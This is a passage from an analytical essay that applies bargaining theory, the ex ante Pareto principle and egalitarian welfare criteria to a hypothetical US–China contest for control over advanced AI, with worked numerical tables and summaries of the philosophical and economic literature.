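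surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*)).

| Chance that the United States wins | US minimum | Chinese minimum | Surplus | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 9% |

At even odds, both powers would accept any split that gives each at least 1 percent. As the odds move apart, the smallest share the favourite would accept rises steeply, while the other side's falls to almost nothing. An even split has utility log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.7, so the United States accepts it as long as 4*p* is no more than 3.7. China accepts it as long as 4(1 − *p*) is no more than 3.7, so both prefer an even split to the contest when *p* is between about 8 and 92 percent.

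Outside that range, they can still agree on unequal shares. If the United States has a 99 percent chance of winning, it could take 9,900 units and leave China 100, and both would be better off than in the contest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) had already suggested such a deal, because a power would value a guaranteed 20 percent of everything more than a 20 percent chance of all of it.

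The size of the surplus depends heavily on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. With square-root utility, the surplus would be 49 percent of the total at even odds and 18 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning. With utility proportional to resources, each side would demand a share equal to its chance of winning, leaving no surplus.

### Whether to wait

Forethought argues that the powers should sign as early as they can. If both reason well from the same evidence, their estimate of *p* is a martingale, meaning that today's estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow. If they expected it to rise, they would already have raised it. The surplus is a concave function of *p*, so by Jensen's inequality, its average falls when the odds spread out. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance now, and news will move this to 95 or 65 percent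 with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 units today and will average 6,632 after the news.

Forethought also claims that waiting improves each side's fallback, meaning what it can expect without a deal, "in certainty-equivalent terms". The average certainty equivalent does rise: if the odds start even and are equally likely to move to 90 or 10 percent, the US certainty equivalent goes from 100 units to either 3,981 or 2.5, which averages 1,992. But the expected utility of racing is 2 before the odds change and either 3.6 or 0.4 afterwards, which still averages 2. A power with logarithmic utility therefore values an even chance of 3,981 or 2.5 units at exactly 100. Racing is no more attractive to a power that plans to wait, and the apparent gain comes from averaging amounts without accounting for the power's aversion to risk.

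The leader can still have a reason to hold out because of how the bargaining works. Suppose the powers always divide the surplus equally. With an 80 percent chance, the United States would get 5,789 units by signing today. After the news, it would get either 8,154 or 5,186. On average, waiting gives the United States more, in utility as well as in units, and gives China less. But both would rather sign at once for the average of the two later deals, 6,670 units for the United States and 3,330 for China, than wait. Any plan to sign later is a gamble over how to divide the same 10,000 units, and two risk-averse powers would both prefer to have its average for certain. So Forethought is right that an early deal can benefit both sides, even though the fallback does not improve in utility.

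The argument considers only news about who will win. By waiting, the parties may also learn more about what they are giving up. Forethought recalls that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums. For deals among individuals, it suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit early, perhaps to 10 percent, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them.

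### Keeping the deal

No higher authority can hold a great power to the deal if it pulls ahead and prefers to break it, and a state about to gain control of nearly everything has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation. In the model, a power that breaks an even split gives up a utility of 3.7 for a gamble that yields 4 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so cheating raises its expected utility only if the chance of success is above about 92 percent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a state might even risk catastrophic damage in such a gamble.

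Forethought's first remedy is for both powers to grow in step, each ready to retaliate against small violations. This works if each can observe the other's capabilities, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons similarly relied on satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable, and the two powers might likewise each keep a means of disabling the other's AI. The weakness of this remedy is that a power might secretly assemble the decisive technology.

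The powers could also agree for a limited period, for example by dividing only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth to them. But whoever is stronger when the period ends will dictate the new terms, so both sides may race to be stronger by then.

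AI might make firmer commitments possible. Each power could hand authority to systems that would retaliate even when doing so no longer served a purpose, or that would damage their own side if it cheated. In the model, destroying half of a cheater's winnings would be enough, because it would leave the cheater with the 5,000 units it already had. The other side would still have to verify that these systems work as described. Alternatively, the powers could build a joint military force under AI systems bound to enforce the treaty, or merge some of their functions, as the members of the European Union did with trade policy and currency.

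Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not, and points out that a sufficiently attractive deal can be worth signing even if it might collapse. At even odds, a power that keeps its own word should accept the split if it thinks the chance of losing everything to a cheating rival is below 46 percent, because 54 percent of 3.7 is as much as the contest offers. A power with a 90 percent chance of winning should accept only if that chance of losing everything is below 3 percent, so it needs much stronger guarantees than an equal rival would.

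### When both expect to win

Forethought's deals don't depend on disagreement about the odds. Suppose now that the two powers do disagree, and each is 95 percent sure it will win. Each then values the contest at 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, slightly more than the 3.7 it would get from an even split. Each would demand at least 6,310 units to give up the contest, or about 12,619 in total, but only 10,000 exist. By their own beliefs, both have higher expected utility in the contest than in the even split, so the ex ante Pareto principle ranks the contest higher. It doesn't rank any other guaranteed division above the contest either, because at least one side would always receive less than it demands.

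Confidence this high is necessary only because logarithmic utility makes losing so bad. With square-root utility, two powers would both prefer the race if each put its own chance of winning above about 70 percent. If half of control has a utility of 0.5, as in the sure equal split, anything above 50 percent is enough. In Forethought's model, a deal is still possible when the disagreement is smaller. If the United States gives itself an 80 percent chance and China gives itself 60 percent, the United States values the contest at 3.2 and China values it at 2.4, and both still prefer an even split.

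Leaders speak as if they expect to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites President Donald Trump's insistence that the United States is ahead of China and everyone else and will stay ahead. Such statements are weak evidence of private beliefs, since a government can gain bargaining power by sounding confident. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that choose between racing to build superintelligence and pausing together. The more certain these states are that superintelligence is possible, the more they tend to race. Moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which a pause is rational, because neither side is sure that it could win at all.

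### Agreement for opposite reasons

If both powers want the race only because each expects to beat the other, their agreement is an example of what Mongin (2015) calls spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. Mongin imagines a small, poor country that could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will end, which they would welcome. The others treasure the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to add only a little convenience. Each group would oppose the bridge if it shared the other's expectations.

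Mongin argues that an observer who ranks options for a society needs reasons, and that a bare preference isn't one. Under the Pareto principle, the observer relies only on the citizens' preferences and their reasons for them. When those reasons contradict each other, the observer has no ground for endorsing the shared conclusion. The two powers' reasons conflict in this way, since the United States would value the race at only 0.2 and prefer the split if it adopted China's view of the odds. Mongin concludes only that unanimity of this kind does not oblige the observer to prefer the race, not that the race is worse than the split.

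The same problem arises with rules for making decisions. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all favour requiring a two-thirds majority, because each camp believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side.

Shared pessimism can be just as misleading. If each power gives itself a 5 percent chance of winning, both would sign a very wasteful agreement that left each with 10 units, even though at least one of them would prefer to race whatever odds they agreed on. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that spurious unanimity can arise even among people who share a set of beliefs. For example, if the powers agreed only that the US chance was between 5 and 95 percent, and each planned for the figure worst for itself, both would sign the wasteful agreement.

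Mongin finds that even shared beliefs can mislead, which is a problem for the obvious repair of respecting unanimous preferences only when the parties also agree about the probabilities and about which outcomes are better. In his example, two people each draw a ball from an urn containing many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. Neither sees the other's ball. Each then says whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will say odd, since the other ball is probably black. If both say odd, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even and the observer should reject the judgement they share.

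If the two people told each other their answers, they would make the same inference. Mongin connects this with the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that people who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly continue to disagree. So if two powers each remain 95 percent sure of winning, they either started from different probabilities or do not fully know each other's estimates. In the second case, exchanging information might make them no longer want to race.

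There is also a formal obstacle to respecting every unanimous preference. Mongin reports a theorem for cases where the parties' beliefs differ. Under some technical conditions, an observer who ranks options by expected utility and follows the weak Pareto principle has to copy one party's probabilities or one party's utilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* finds a similar conflict even for observers who take account of the parties' beliefs more flexibly.

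Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, avoid the conflict by separating two sources of uncertainty. They apply the Pareto principle to risks whose probabilities everyone shares, such as a coin toss, but not to matters on which people's beliefs may differ. An evaluator taking this approach would respect the powers' unanimous view of a deliberate coin toss for control, but would not have to respect their unanimous view of a technological race, even if both put the odds at 50–50.

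### Ruling out bets

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, look for a smaller change that doesn't rule out useful deals. They compare two trades. Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, because Ann thinks the chance is two in three and Bill thinks it is one in three. Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90 percent chance of success but won't risk her own money, so Barry puts up $1 million in return for half the profit. He gives it only a 30 percent chance but doesn't mind risk. Beliefs differ in both cases, but only the bet depends on the difference. Agnes and Barry would still want their deal if he shared her optimism.

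Under the no-betting condition, one option is better than another if it satisfies two requirements:

1. Every party that the choice affects prefers it, given that party's own beliefs.
2. There is at least one set of probabilities under which all of them would still prefer it if they all held those beliefs.

The race fails the second requirement when the alternative is an even split. The United States would prefer racing only if *p* were above 92 percent, and China only if *p* were below 8 percent, so no single value of *p* would make both prefer it. Under this condition, the Pareto principle therefore no longer ranks the race above the split. It doesn't rank the split higher either, because both powers in fact prefer to race. Gilboa and colleagues designed the condition only to remove rankings, not to add them. They also prove that it never favours a pure bet, in which parties that don't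 seek risk exchange guaranteed holdings for shares of the same total that vary from state to state.

The condition still supports the split when the United States gives itself an 80 percent chance and China gives itself 60 percent. Both governments want the split, and they would also want it if they agreed that the odds were even. An evaluator can check the second requirement using only the parties' utilities, which helps when governments may misstate their beliefs.

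Some deals look like bets but pass, because the parties gain from having different values, not different odds. In an example from Forethought, Ava and Ben agree that a certain moral theory has a 10 percent chance of being correct. Ava thinks resources will do a hundred times as much good if it is, while Ben values them the same either way. Each starts with 50 units whether or not the theory is correct. They agree that Ben will give Ava all of his units if it is correct and receive 6 of hers if it is not. His expected utility rises from 50 to 50.4, and hers rises from 545 to about 1,040.

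The condition has a loophole, because the single set of probabilities in the second requirement can be one that nobody holds. Gilboa and colleagues describe two investors, Abigail and Bart, who are each certain of a different outcome, in which a project makes money for them and nothing for the other. In a third outcome, which neither thinks possible, both would profit. The project passes the test because both would invest if they believed in that third outcome. Similarly, a race could pass because of a scenario in which it makes both powers rich, even if each power is certain that only one of them will benefit.

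Gilboa and colleagues compare their condition with one by the economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong, who consider only beliefs that lie between those of the parties. For the two overconfident powers, that means values of *p* from 5 to 95 percent. An option is inefficient on this approach if, for each of those beliefs, there is some alternative that all the parties would prefer if they shared that belief. The race is inefficient because Forethought's surplus is positive at every value of *p* in the range. At 95 percent, for instance, both powers would prefer 7,000 units for the United States and 3,000 for China. But no single guaranteed division is better for both powers across the whole range. Someone using this approach can therefore condemn the race without naming a division that should replace it, which Gilboa and colleagues are unwilling to do.

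### A machine that rewards the better forecaster

Two parties might build one AI system to act for both instead of racing. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks how such a system should weigh their interests if their beliefs differ. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives everything to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this rule to an equal division, which is worth 20 to each.

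A robot that always gave their utilities the same fixed weights could not follow that rule. Critch proves that, to be Pareto optimal, a machine has to choose its actions to maximise

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × (Alice's expected utility) + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × (Bob's expected utility),

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are starting weights, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to what the machine has since observed. Each expected utility uses that person's own beliefs. If the starting weights are equal, one red reading gives Alice's interests nine times the weight of Bob's. Three separate readings of this kind would make the ratio 729 to 1. If the two had the same beliefs, *P*₁ and *P*₂ would always be equal, and the weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's sum of utilities.

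The proof starts from the fact that a Pareto optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of the parties' initial expected utilities. Each party's expected utility is a sum over everything the machine might observe, weighted by the probability that party gave each possible observation. Once the machine makes an observation, the probability each party gave it multiplies that party's original weight.

The rule gives the two overconfident powers a better option than racing, provided that the loser's share can depend on who was right. Suppose a joint machine could tell which power would have won. Each power gave its own victory a probability of 95 percent, so the machine would weight the side that was right 19 to 1. With logarithmic utility, that side gets 9,500 units and the other gets 500. Each power expects a utility of about 3.91 from this arrangement, compared with 3.8 from the race. The arrangement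 also passes the no-betting test against the race, because both powers would prefer it at even odds too.

Compared with an even split, however, the same arrangement is a bet and fails the test. The robot's rule for the cake also fails, because no single probability of red makes both Alice and Bob prefer it to equal halves. Critch's theorem describes what the parties would forgo, by their own beliefs, if the weights never changed. Someone who regards spurious unanimity as worthless can accept the theorem and still deny that the machine's policy is better for society. With enough observations, the policy may give almost all control to whichever side forecast the machine's inputs better, regardless of that side's aims.

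Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. If Bob knows something that Alice doesn't, she should want to buy his information before betting against him. Pareto optimality alone doesn't make the bargain fair, since a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. The parties may also lie about their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without an agreement.

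### "Firm X" or "whoever wins"

Even when the parties agree on the odds, questions remain about how to apply the principle. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, points out that a person's prospects can depend on how the evaluator identifies that person. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* illustrates this with a doctor who has one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. The doctor knows that Ms Smith arrived first, but not whether she is Alice or Belinda. If the first to arrive gets the whole dose, Alice and Belinda each have an even chance of getting it. But when the same two patients are identified by surname, Ms Smith is certain to get it and Ms Jones is certain not to.

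The same thing happens if firm X and firm Y face a fair draw for control and the alternative is the costly equal split.

| Names for the two parties | Fair draw | Costly equal split | Pareto ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm X, firm Y | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.45 | Fair draw is better |
| Whoever wins the draw, whoever loses it | 1, 0 | 0.45, 0.45 | None |

An evaluator knows that each pair of names refers to each firm exactly once. Anyone can introduce a name such as "Victor" for whichever firm will win, which counts against insisting on ordinary names. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that choosing one set of names as the proper one would itself be a moral decision, whereas the Pareto principle was supposed to require only concern for each person's prospects.

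One way to complete the principle is to call an option better if it is Pareto superior under at least one set of names. This turns the principle into a form of utilitarianism. Suppose A is the fixed winner. An evaluator could toss an unrelated coin and, before looking, introduce one name for "A if heads, B if tails" and another for "B if heads, A if tails". Under these names, each party has an expected utility of 0.5, more than the 0.45 from the costly equal split, so the fixed winner would count as better for everyone even though B is certain to get nothing.

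Mahtani favours the opposite fix, which requires an option to be superior under every suitable set of names. The sure equal split and shared fate still rank above the costly equal split, because both parties get the same utility in each state whatever the evaluator calls them. The fair draw no longer ranks above the costly equal split. It also no longer ties with the sure equal split, as it did under the strong version, so someone who cares about equality can prefer the sure equal split.

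But this repair also removes the Pareto argument for Forethought's deal. At even odds, the United States and China both prefer 5,000 units to the contest, but whichever country would win does better with 10,000. The principle would also no longer support insurance between two homeowners when lightning is certain to strike exactly one of their houses. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that the repair would stop people from using random selection to allocate things fairly.

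These drawbacks are a reason to give some weight to the names the parties know themselves by. The United States can ask what a treaty would do for the United States, but nobody can yet negotiate as the eventual winner. That explains why the two powers would sign, though an outside evaluator may still care how the eventual loser fares. For practical decisions, Mahtani, in *Names that contain multitudes*, recommends that policymakers check whether designating the affected people in other ways would change their choice. For a treaty on AI, they could draw up one table for the United States and China and another for the eventual winner and loser.

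## Egalitarian criteria and how they rank the same options

An even contest for control gives both powers equal prospects but unequal outcomes, so an egalitarian has to decide whether to measure inequality in prospects or in outcomes. Ex ante egalitarianism uses the parties' expected utilities, and ex post egalitarianism uses the utilities they end up with. Both criteria can rank the option with a fixed winner, which the Pareto principle leaves unranked.

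The usual baseline is the utilitarian average, which ignores both kinds of inequality. For *n* parties, where E[*u*₁] is the first party's expected utility, the score of an option is

(E[*u*₁] + … + E[*u*ₙ]) / *n*.

The fixed winner scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as the sure equal split, the fair draw and shared fate. Only the costly equal split does worse, at 0.45. The average is the same whether an evaluator averages over states or parties first. Under egalitarian criteria, the order can change the result, and most of their disagreements come from that order.

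To take account of inequality, most of these criteria apply an increasing, strictly concave function φ to utilities before adding them up, so an extra unit of utility counts for less the more a party already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) explains the effect through the Pigou–Dalton condition. Under this condition, transferring utility from a better-off person to a worse-off person improves an outcome if it narrows the gap between them. Such a transfer raises the sum of the transformed utilities but leaves the plain sum of utilities unchanged.

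How much it rises depends on the function. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent choosing between a city, where a sick child could get treatment, and a suburb, where a healthy child would thrive. Derek Parfit, another philosopher, gave the healthy child 20 and the sick child 10 in the city, against 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, 34 to 30, and also ranks higher when φ is the square root, by 8 to 7.63. The city ranks higher only with a more sharply curved function such as −1/*u*, and then only narrowly, by −0.150 to −0.151.

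The next table uses the square root as φ for every criterion that requires one. The function applies to utilities, not to shares of control, so it represents only the evaluator's concern for whoever has less utility.

| Criterion | Sure equal split | Fair draw | Fixed winner | Shared fate | Costly equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Ex ante egalitarian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
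| Ex post sum, per head | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Fleurbaey's criterion | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Ex ante maximin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Ex post maximin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Scores can be compared only within a row. The ex post sum is an average of square roots, so its 0.71 for the sure equal split cannot be compared with the other criteria's scores for that split.

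### Equality of prospects

Ex ante egalitarianism first works out each party's expected utility and then applies φ:

φ⁻¹[(φ(E[*u*₁]) + … + φ(E[*u*ₙ])) / *n*].

Here φ⁻¹ is the inverse of φ, so if φ is the square root, φ⁻¹ is squaring. The result is the equally distributed equivalent of the parties' expected utilities, the level that would be just as good as the actual distribution if every party had it. For the fixed winner, this is ((√1 + √0)/2)² = 0.25. An evaluator using this criterion would therefore accept an agreement that reduced each party's expected utility from 0.5 to just above 0.25 rather than let A be certain to win.

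The criterion ranks the fair draw above the fixed winner, as Diamond wanted. It also satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle, because the score rises whenever any party's expected utility rises. When people differ in their attitudes to risk, an evaluator can instead measure each person's prospects by their certainty-equivalent well-being. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025) construct fair ex ante criteria this way in *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*.

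The weakness of the approach is that it gives the fair draw the same 0.5 as the sure equal split, even though the draw is certain to leave one party with nothing. Fleurbaey gives an example in which climate change will either help the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. In both scenarios, the distribution of well-being is much worse than it would have been without climate change. But if the possible gains keep everyone's expected utility from falling, climate change counts as harmless under ex ante egalitarianism.

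The criterion's ranking of lotteries conflicts with its ranking of outcomes. After the toss, one party has 1 and the other has 0, and the formula gives this outcome 0.25. The equal split scores 0.45 however the coin lands, so it is better in both states. Yet before the toss, the fair draw ranks higher, at 0.5. This violates statewise dominance, and whether such a violation is worse than overruling the parties' preferences is disputed.

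### Equality of outcomes

The most common form of ex post egalitarianism applies φ to the utilities in each state and takes the expected value of the result:

E[(φ(*u*₁) + … + φ(*u*ₙ)) / *n*].

For the costly equal split, this is √0.45, or about 0.67. For the fair draw, it is (√1 + √0)/2 = 0.5 in each state, so both splits rank above the draw. The criterion can't violate dominance, because it gives each outcome a fixed score and averages those scores over the states.

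Measuring outcomes instead of prospects can also change who counts as worst off. In one of Fleurbaey's examples, an insurer who can't observe wealth serves rich people with a high risk of loss and poor people with a low risk. If enough people are high-risk, compulsory full insurance at a common price lowers the expected utility of the poor group, so an ex ante egalitarian rejects it. But the people who end up worst off are the poor who suffer a loss, and they gain from the insurance. The only people it makes worse off are the poor who would have avoided a loss. An ex post egalitarian who is sufficiently averse to inequality therefore approves the policy.

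Philosophers call the ex post sum "prioritarian" because it gives priority to people at low levels of well-being without comparing them with anyone else. In Parfit's analogy, people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, derive the formula from five conditions. These are the strong Pareto principle and the Pigou–Dalton condition (both for outcomes without risk), continuity, society's use of expected values, and "prospect independence of the unconcerned". Under the last condition, the ranking of two options does not depend on the utility levels of people whose utility is the same under both in every state. They argue, for example, that new archaeological evidence that Cleopatra had a miserable life should not affect today's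 policies.

Shared fate never creates inequality, and both parties prefer it to the costly equal split. Yet the ex post sum ranks the costly split higher, at 0.67 against 0.5. It would even rank a guaranteed 0.26 for each party above shared fate, since √0.26 is about 0.51. The function φ is meant to express concern about A having more than B, but it also applies to the difference between A's utility on heads and A's utility on tails, so it makes the evaluator more cautious than the parties are. Fleurbaey asks what could justify such paternalism when there is no inequality to prevent.

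One possible defence is to question the utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers dropping the assumption that a person's interest in a gamble is its expected well-being. Suppose the numbers in the table measured well-being independently of the parties' choices between gambles, and each party judged gambles by the expected square root of its well-being. Both parties would then prefer a guaranteed 0.45 to an even chance of 1 or 0. The ex post sum would match their preference, but Fleurbaey's criterion would go against it by ranking shared fate higher. This defence isn't available for the five options, because their utilities come from the parties' own choices between gambles. Still, anyone applying the formulas to a real treaty would first have to decide what the numbers measure.

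### Fleurbaey's criterion

Fleurbaey's "expected equally distributed equivalent" changes the point at which the evaluator undoes φ. For each state, the evaluator first calculates the equally distributed equivalent of the outcome,

*e* = φ⁻¹[(φ(*u*₁) + … + φ(*u*ₙ)) / *n*],

and then takes the expected value over the states:

*p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + … .

In the fair draw, each state has an equivalent of ((√1 + √0)/2)² = 0.25, so the option scores 0.25. Under shared fate, everyone has 1 on heads and 0 on tails, so the equivalents are 1 and 0, and the option scores their average, 0.5. Whenever the parties are equal within a state, squaring cancels the square root, so φ does not affect how the criterion treats risk that everyone shares.

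The criterion therefore avoids both faults. It ranks the costly equal split above the fair draw, as it should for anyone concerned about inequality that is certain to occur, and below shared fate, which both parties prefer to the split. The fair draw and the fixed winner tie for last because each leaves one party with everything in every state.

Fleurbaey arrives at this form through a theorem with three conditions:

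1. Dominance: if an option's outcome is better in every state, the option is better. A weaker version, which requires only that the option be at least as good if its outcome is at least as good in every state, also suffices.
2. Pareto for equal risk: the weak Pareto principle holds for options that leave all parties equally well off in every state.
3. Pareto for no risk: it also holds for options without risk.

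Any complete and consistent ranking that satisfies these conditions must place an option with a higher expected equally distributed equivalent above one with a lower value. If small changes in utilities also never cause jumps in the ranking, this criterion determines the whole ranking, including ties.

The proof works by substitution. Pareto for no risk ensures that every outcome has exactly one equally distributed equivalent. Dominance then lets an evaluator replace the outcome in each state with one in which everybody has that equivalent, give or take an arbitrarily small amount. In each state, the new option leaves everyone equally well off, so Pareto for equal risk ranks it by its expected value. For the fair draw, the substitution produces a guaranteed 0.25 for each party, which is worse than a guaranteed 0.45.

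The three conditions do not require society to dislike inequality. If the equivalent of every outcome is its average utility, the criterion becomes the utilitarian average, which also meets all three. The conditions also do not assume that society maximises an expected value. The formula includes an expected value because the parties' expected utilities decide the ranking when they all face the same risk.

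The evaluator still has to choose how strongly to dislike inequality. Suppose φ(*u*) = *u*^*r*, with *r* between 0 and 1. The fair draw then scores (½)^(1/*r*), which falls from 0.5 when *r* = 1 towards 0 as *r* shrinks. It is below the equal split's score of 0.45 when *r* is less than about 0.87. A much milder dislike of inequality than the square root expresses (*r* = 0.5) is therefore enough to justify giving up a tenth of everyone's expected utility for an agreement.

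### Correlated fortunes

Fleurbaey's criterion takes account of whether the parties win together. Let *q* again be the probability that both get 1, with each party getting 1 half the time. The score is 1 with probability *q*, 0 with probability *q*, and 0.25 otherwise, which gives an average of

0.25 + 0.5*q*.

The fair draw scores 0.25, separate coins for the two parties 0.375, and shared fate 0.5. The utilitarian average, ex ante egalitarianism and the ex post sum each give all three lotteries the same score. Fleurbaey applies the same reasoning to a hazard that threatens two people, with one expected death in every case. Preventing the hazard is most urgent if it is sure to kill exactly one of them, less urgent if each independently has a 50% chance of dying, and least urgent if it is equally likely to kill both or neither.

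Many people have the opposite intuition and would rather accept one certain death than an even chance of two. In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) responds that a one-in-*n* chance that *n* people each gain $10 seems better than a certain $10 for just one of them. By symmetry, he argues, a one-in-*n* chance that they all lose $10 is better than a certain $10 loss for one. He sees no reason for the ranking to reverse when the loss is as large as death. But he allows that someone might abandon the concern for equality when losses are very large and try only to limit the number of victims. An evaluator who took that view of losing control could rank the fair draw above shared fate.

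Adler and colleagues object that the criterion respects people's prospects less than it appears to. Swapping B's utilities between the two equally likely states turns shared fate into the fair draw without changing anyone's prospects. They propose that such a swap should leave the ranking unchanged, a requirement that the ex post sum meets but Fleurbaey's criterion doesn't. The objection has force against anyone who values the criterion mainly because it defers to the parties, but less against someone concerned with outcomes, because the swap turns a lottery with no inequality into one that is certain to be unequal.

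Adler and colleagues also prove that no ranking can satisfy every condition that the two sides find attractive. Their theorem combines three:

- Options under which all parties share the same risk are equally good if they give the same expected utilities.
- Unconcerned parties do not affect the ranking.
- If two options have the same total utility in each state, and only one of them always divides it equally, that one is better.

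The conflict already appears in the five options. Shared fate is as good as the sure equal split, because the parties share its risk and expect 0.5 under both. The sure equal split is better than the fair draw, which has the same total in each state but divides it unequally. So shared fate is better than the fair draw. A wins on heads under both, so when A wins on heads, it is better for B to win on heads than on tails. If unconcerned parties don't matter, it must also be better for B to win on heads when A wins on tails. But when A wins on tails, the lottery is a fair draw if B wins on heads and shared fate if B wins on tails. The fair draw would then be better than shared fate, which contradicts the earlier result.

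The ex post sum gives up the condition on shared risk, and the utilitarian average gives up the preference for equal division. Fleurbaey's criterion gives up the independence of unconcerned parties, except when it coincides with the utilitarian average. Its ranking of a risk that only A takes can therefore depend on B's utility, even if B died long ago. Fleurbaey regards a theorem about such risks as the most serious challenge to his approach. According to *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013), a criterion of his kind can be independent of the utilities of the dead only if it is utilitarian or takes a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if individual utilities stay within certain limits.

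### Looking only at the worst-off party

Maximin criteria dispense with φ and give all the weight to whoever has least. The ex ante version takes the lowest expected utility,

min(E[*u*₁], …, E[*u*ₙ]),

which for the fixed winner is the smaller of 1 and 0. The ex post version takes the lowest utility in each state and then the expected value:

E[min(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ)].

Shared fate scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. The fair draw scores 0, because somebody always has nothing. An evaluator using ex post maximin would rank the fair draw below an agreement that left each party with a utility of only 0.01.

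Ex post maximin belongs to Fleurbaey's class, with the lowest utility as the equally distributed equivalent, so it avoids the same two faults. In the 2006 paper, Fleurbaey derives it by adding a condition called Hammond Equity. Under this condition, if one party is better off than another in every state, a change that lowers the better-off party's utility and raises the worse-off party's can't make things worse, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. This holds whatever the size of the gain and the loss, so moving from utilities of 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.01 can't make things worse.

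A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off parties, then the third, and so on. It therefore ranks 1 and 0.5 above 0.5 for both parties, but still gives the worst off absolute priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a large group of people with a serious chronic illness, one of whom also has occasional headaches. Leximin requires using a pill to stop those headaches from becoming slightly worse instead of curing everyone else in the group. A treaty designer who followed it would have to forgo any benefit to billions of people to prevent a tiny loss to the single worst-off person.

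Computer scientists use both versions of maximin to design procedures for shared decisions. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study where to put a facility when each person wants it nearby. Suppose two people live 2 kilometres apart. If a coin toss decides whose home gets the facility, each person's expected distance from it is 1 kilometre, the same as if it stood halfway between them. The toss is therefore as good as possible by the ex ante standard, but it is twice as bad as the midpoint by the ex post standard, because one of them always ends up 2 kilometres away.

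The choice of standard also affects what a designer can achieve when people may lie. Barak and Talgam-Cohen consider procedures under which nobody can reduce their expected distance by misreporting where they live. When people live along a line, tossing a coin to choose between the leftmost and rightmost homes meets this requirement and is optimal ex ante. By the ex post standard, no such procedure can guarantee better than 1.5 times the optimum. In spaces with many dimensions, the ex ante standard loses this advantage because the best guarantee under both standards approaches twice the optimum, which a designer could achieve by always letting the same person decide.

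### Weighting parties by rank

Between the average and maximin lies the generalised Gini family. These criteria order the parties from worst off to best off in each state and give larger weights to lower ranks. If *u*₍₁₎ is the utility of whoever is worst off in a state and *u*₍ₙ₎ that of whoever is best off, the score is

*a*₁E[*u*₍₁₎] + … + *a*ₙE[*u*₍ₙ₎], with *a*₁ > … > *a*ₙ > 0.

With two parties and weights of ¾ and ¼, the fair draw scores ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = 0.25, and all five scores match those in the row for Fleurbaey's criterion. Equal weights would give the utilitarian average, and putting all the weight on the lowest rank would give ex post maximin. The costly equal split ranks above the fair draw when the worse-off party's weight exceeds 0.55.

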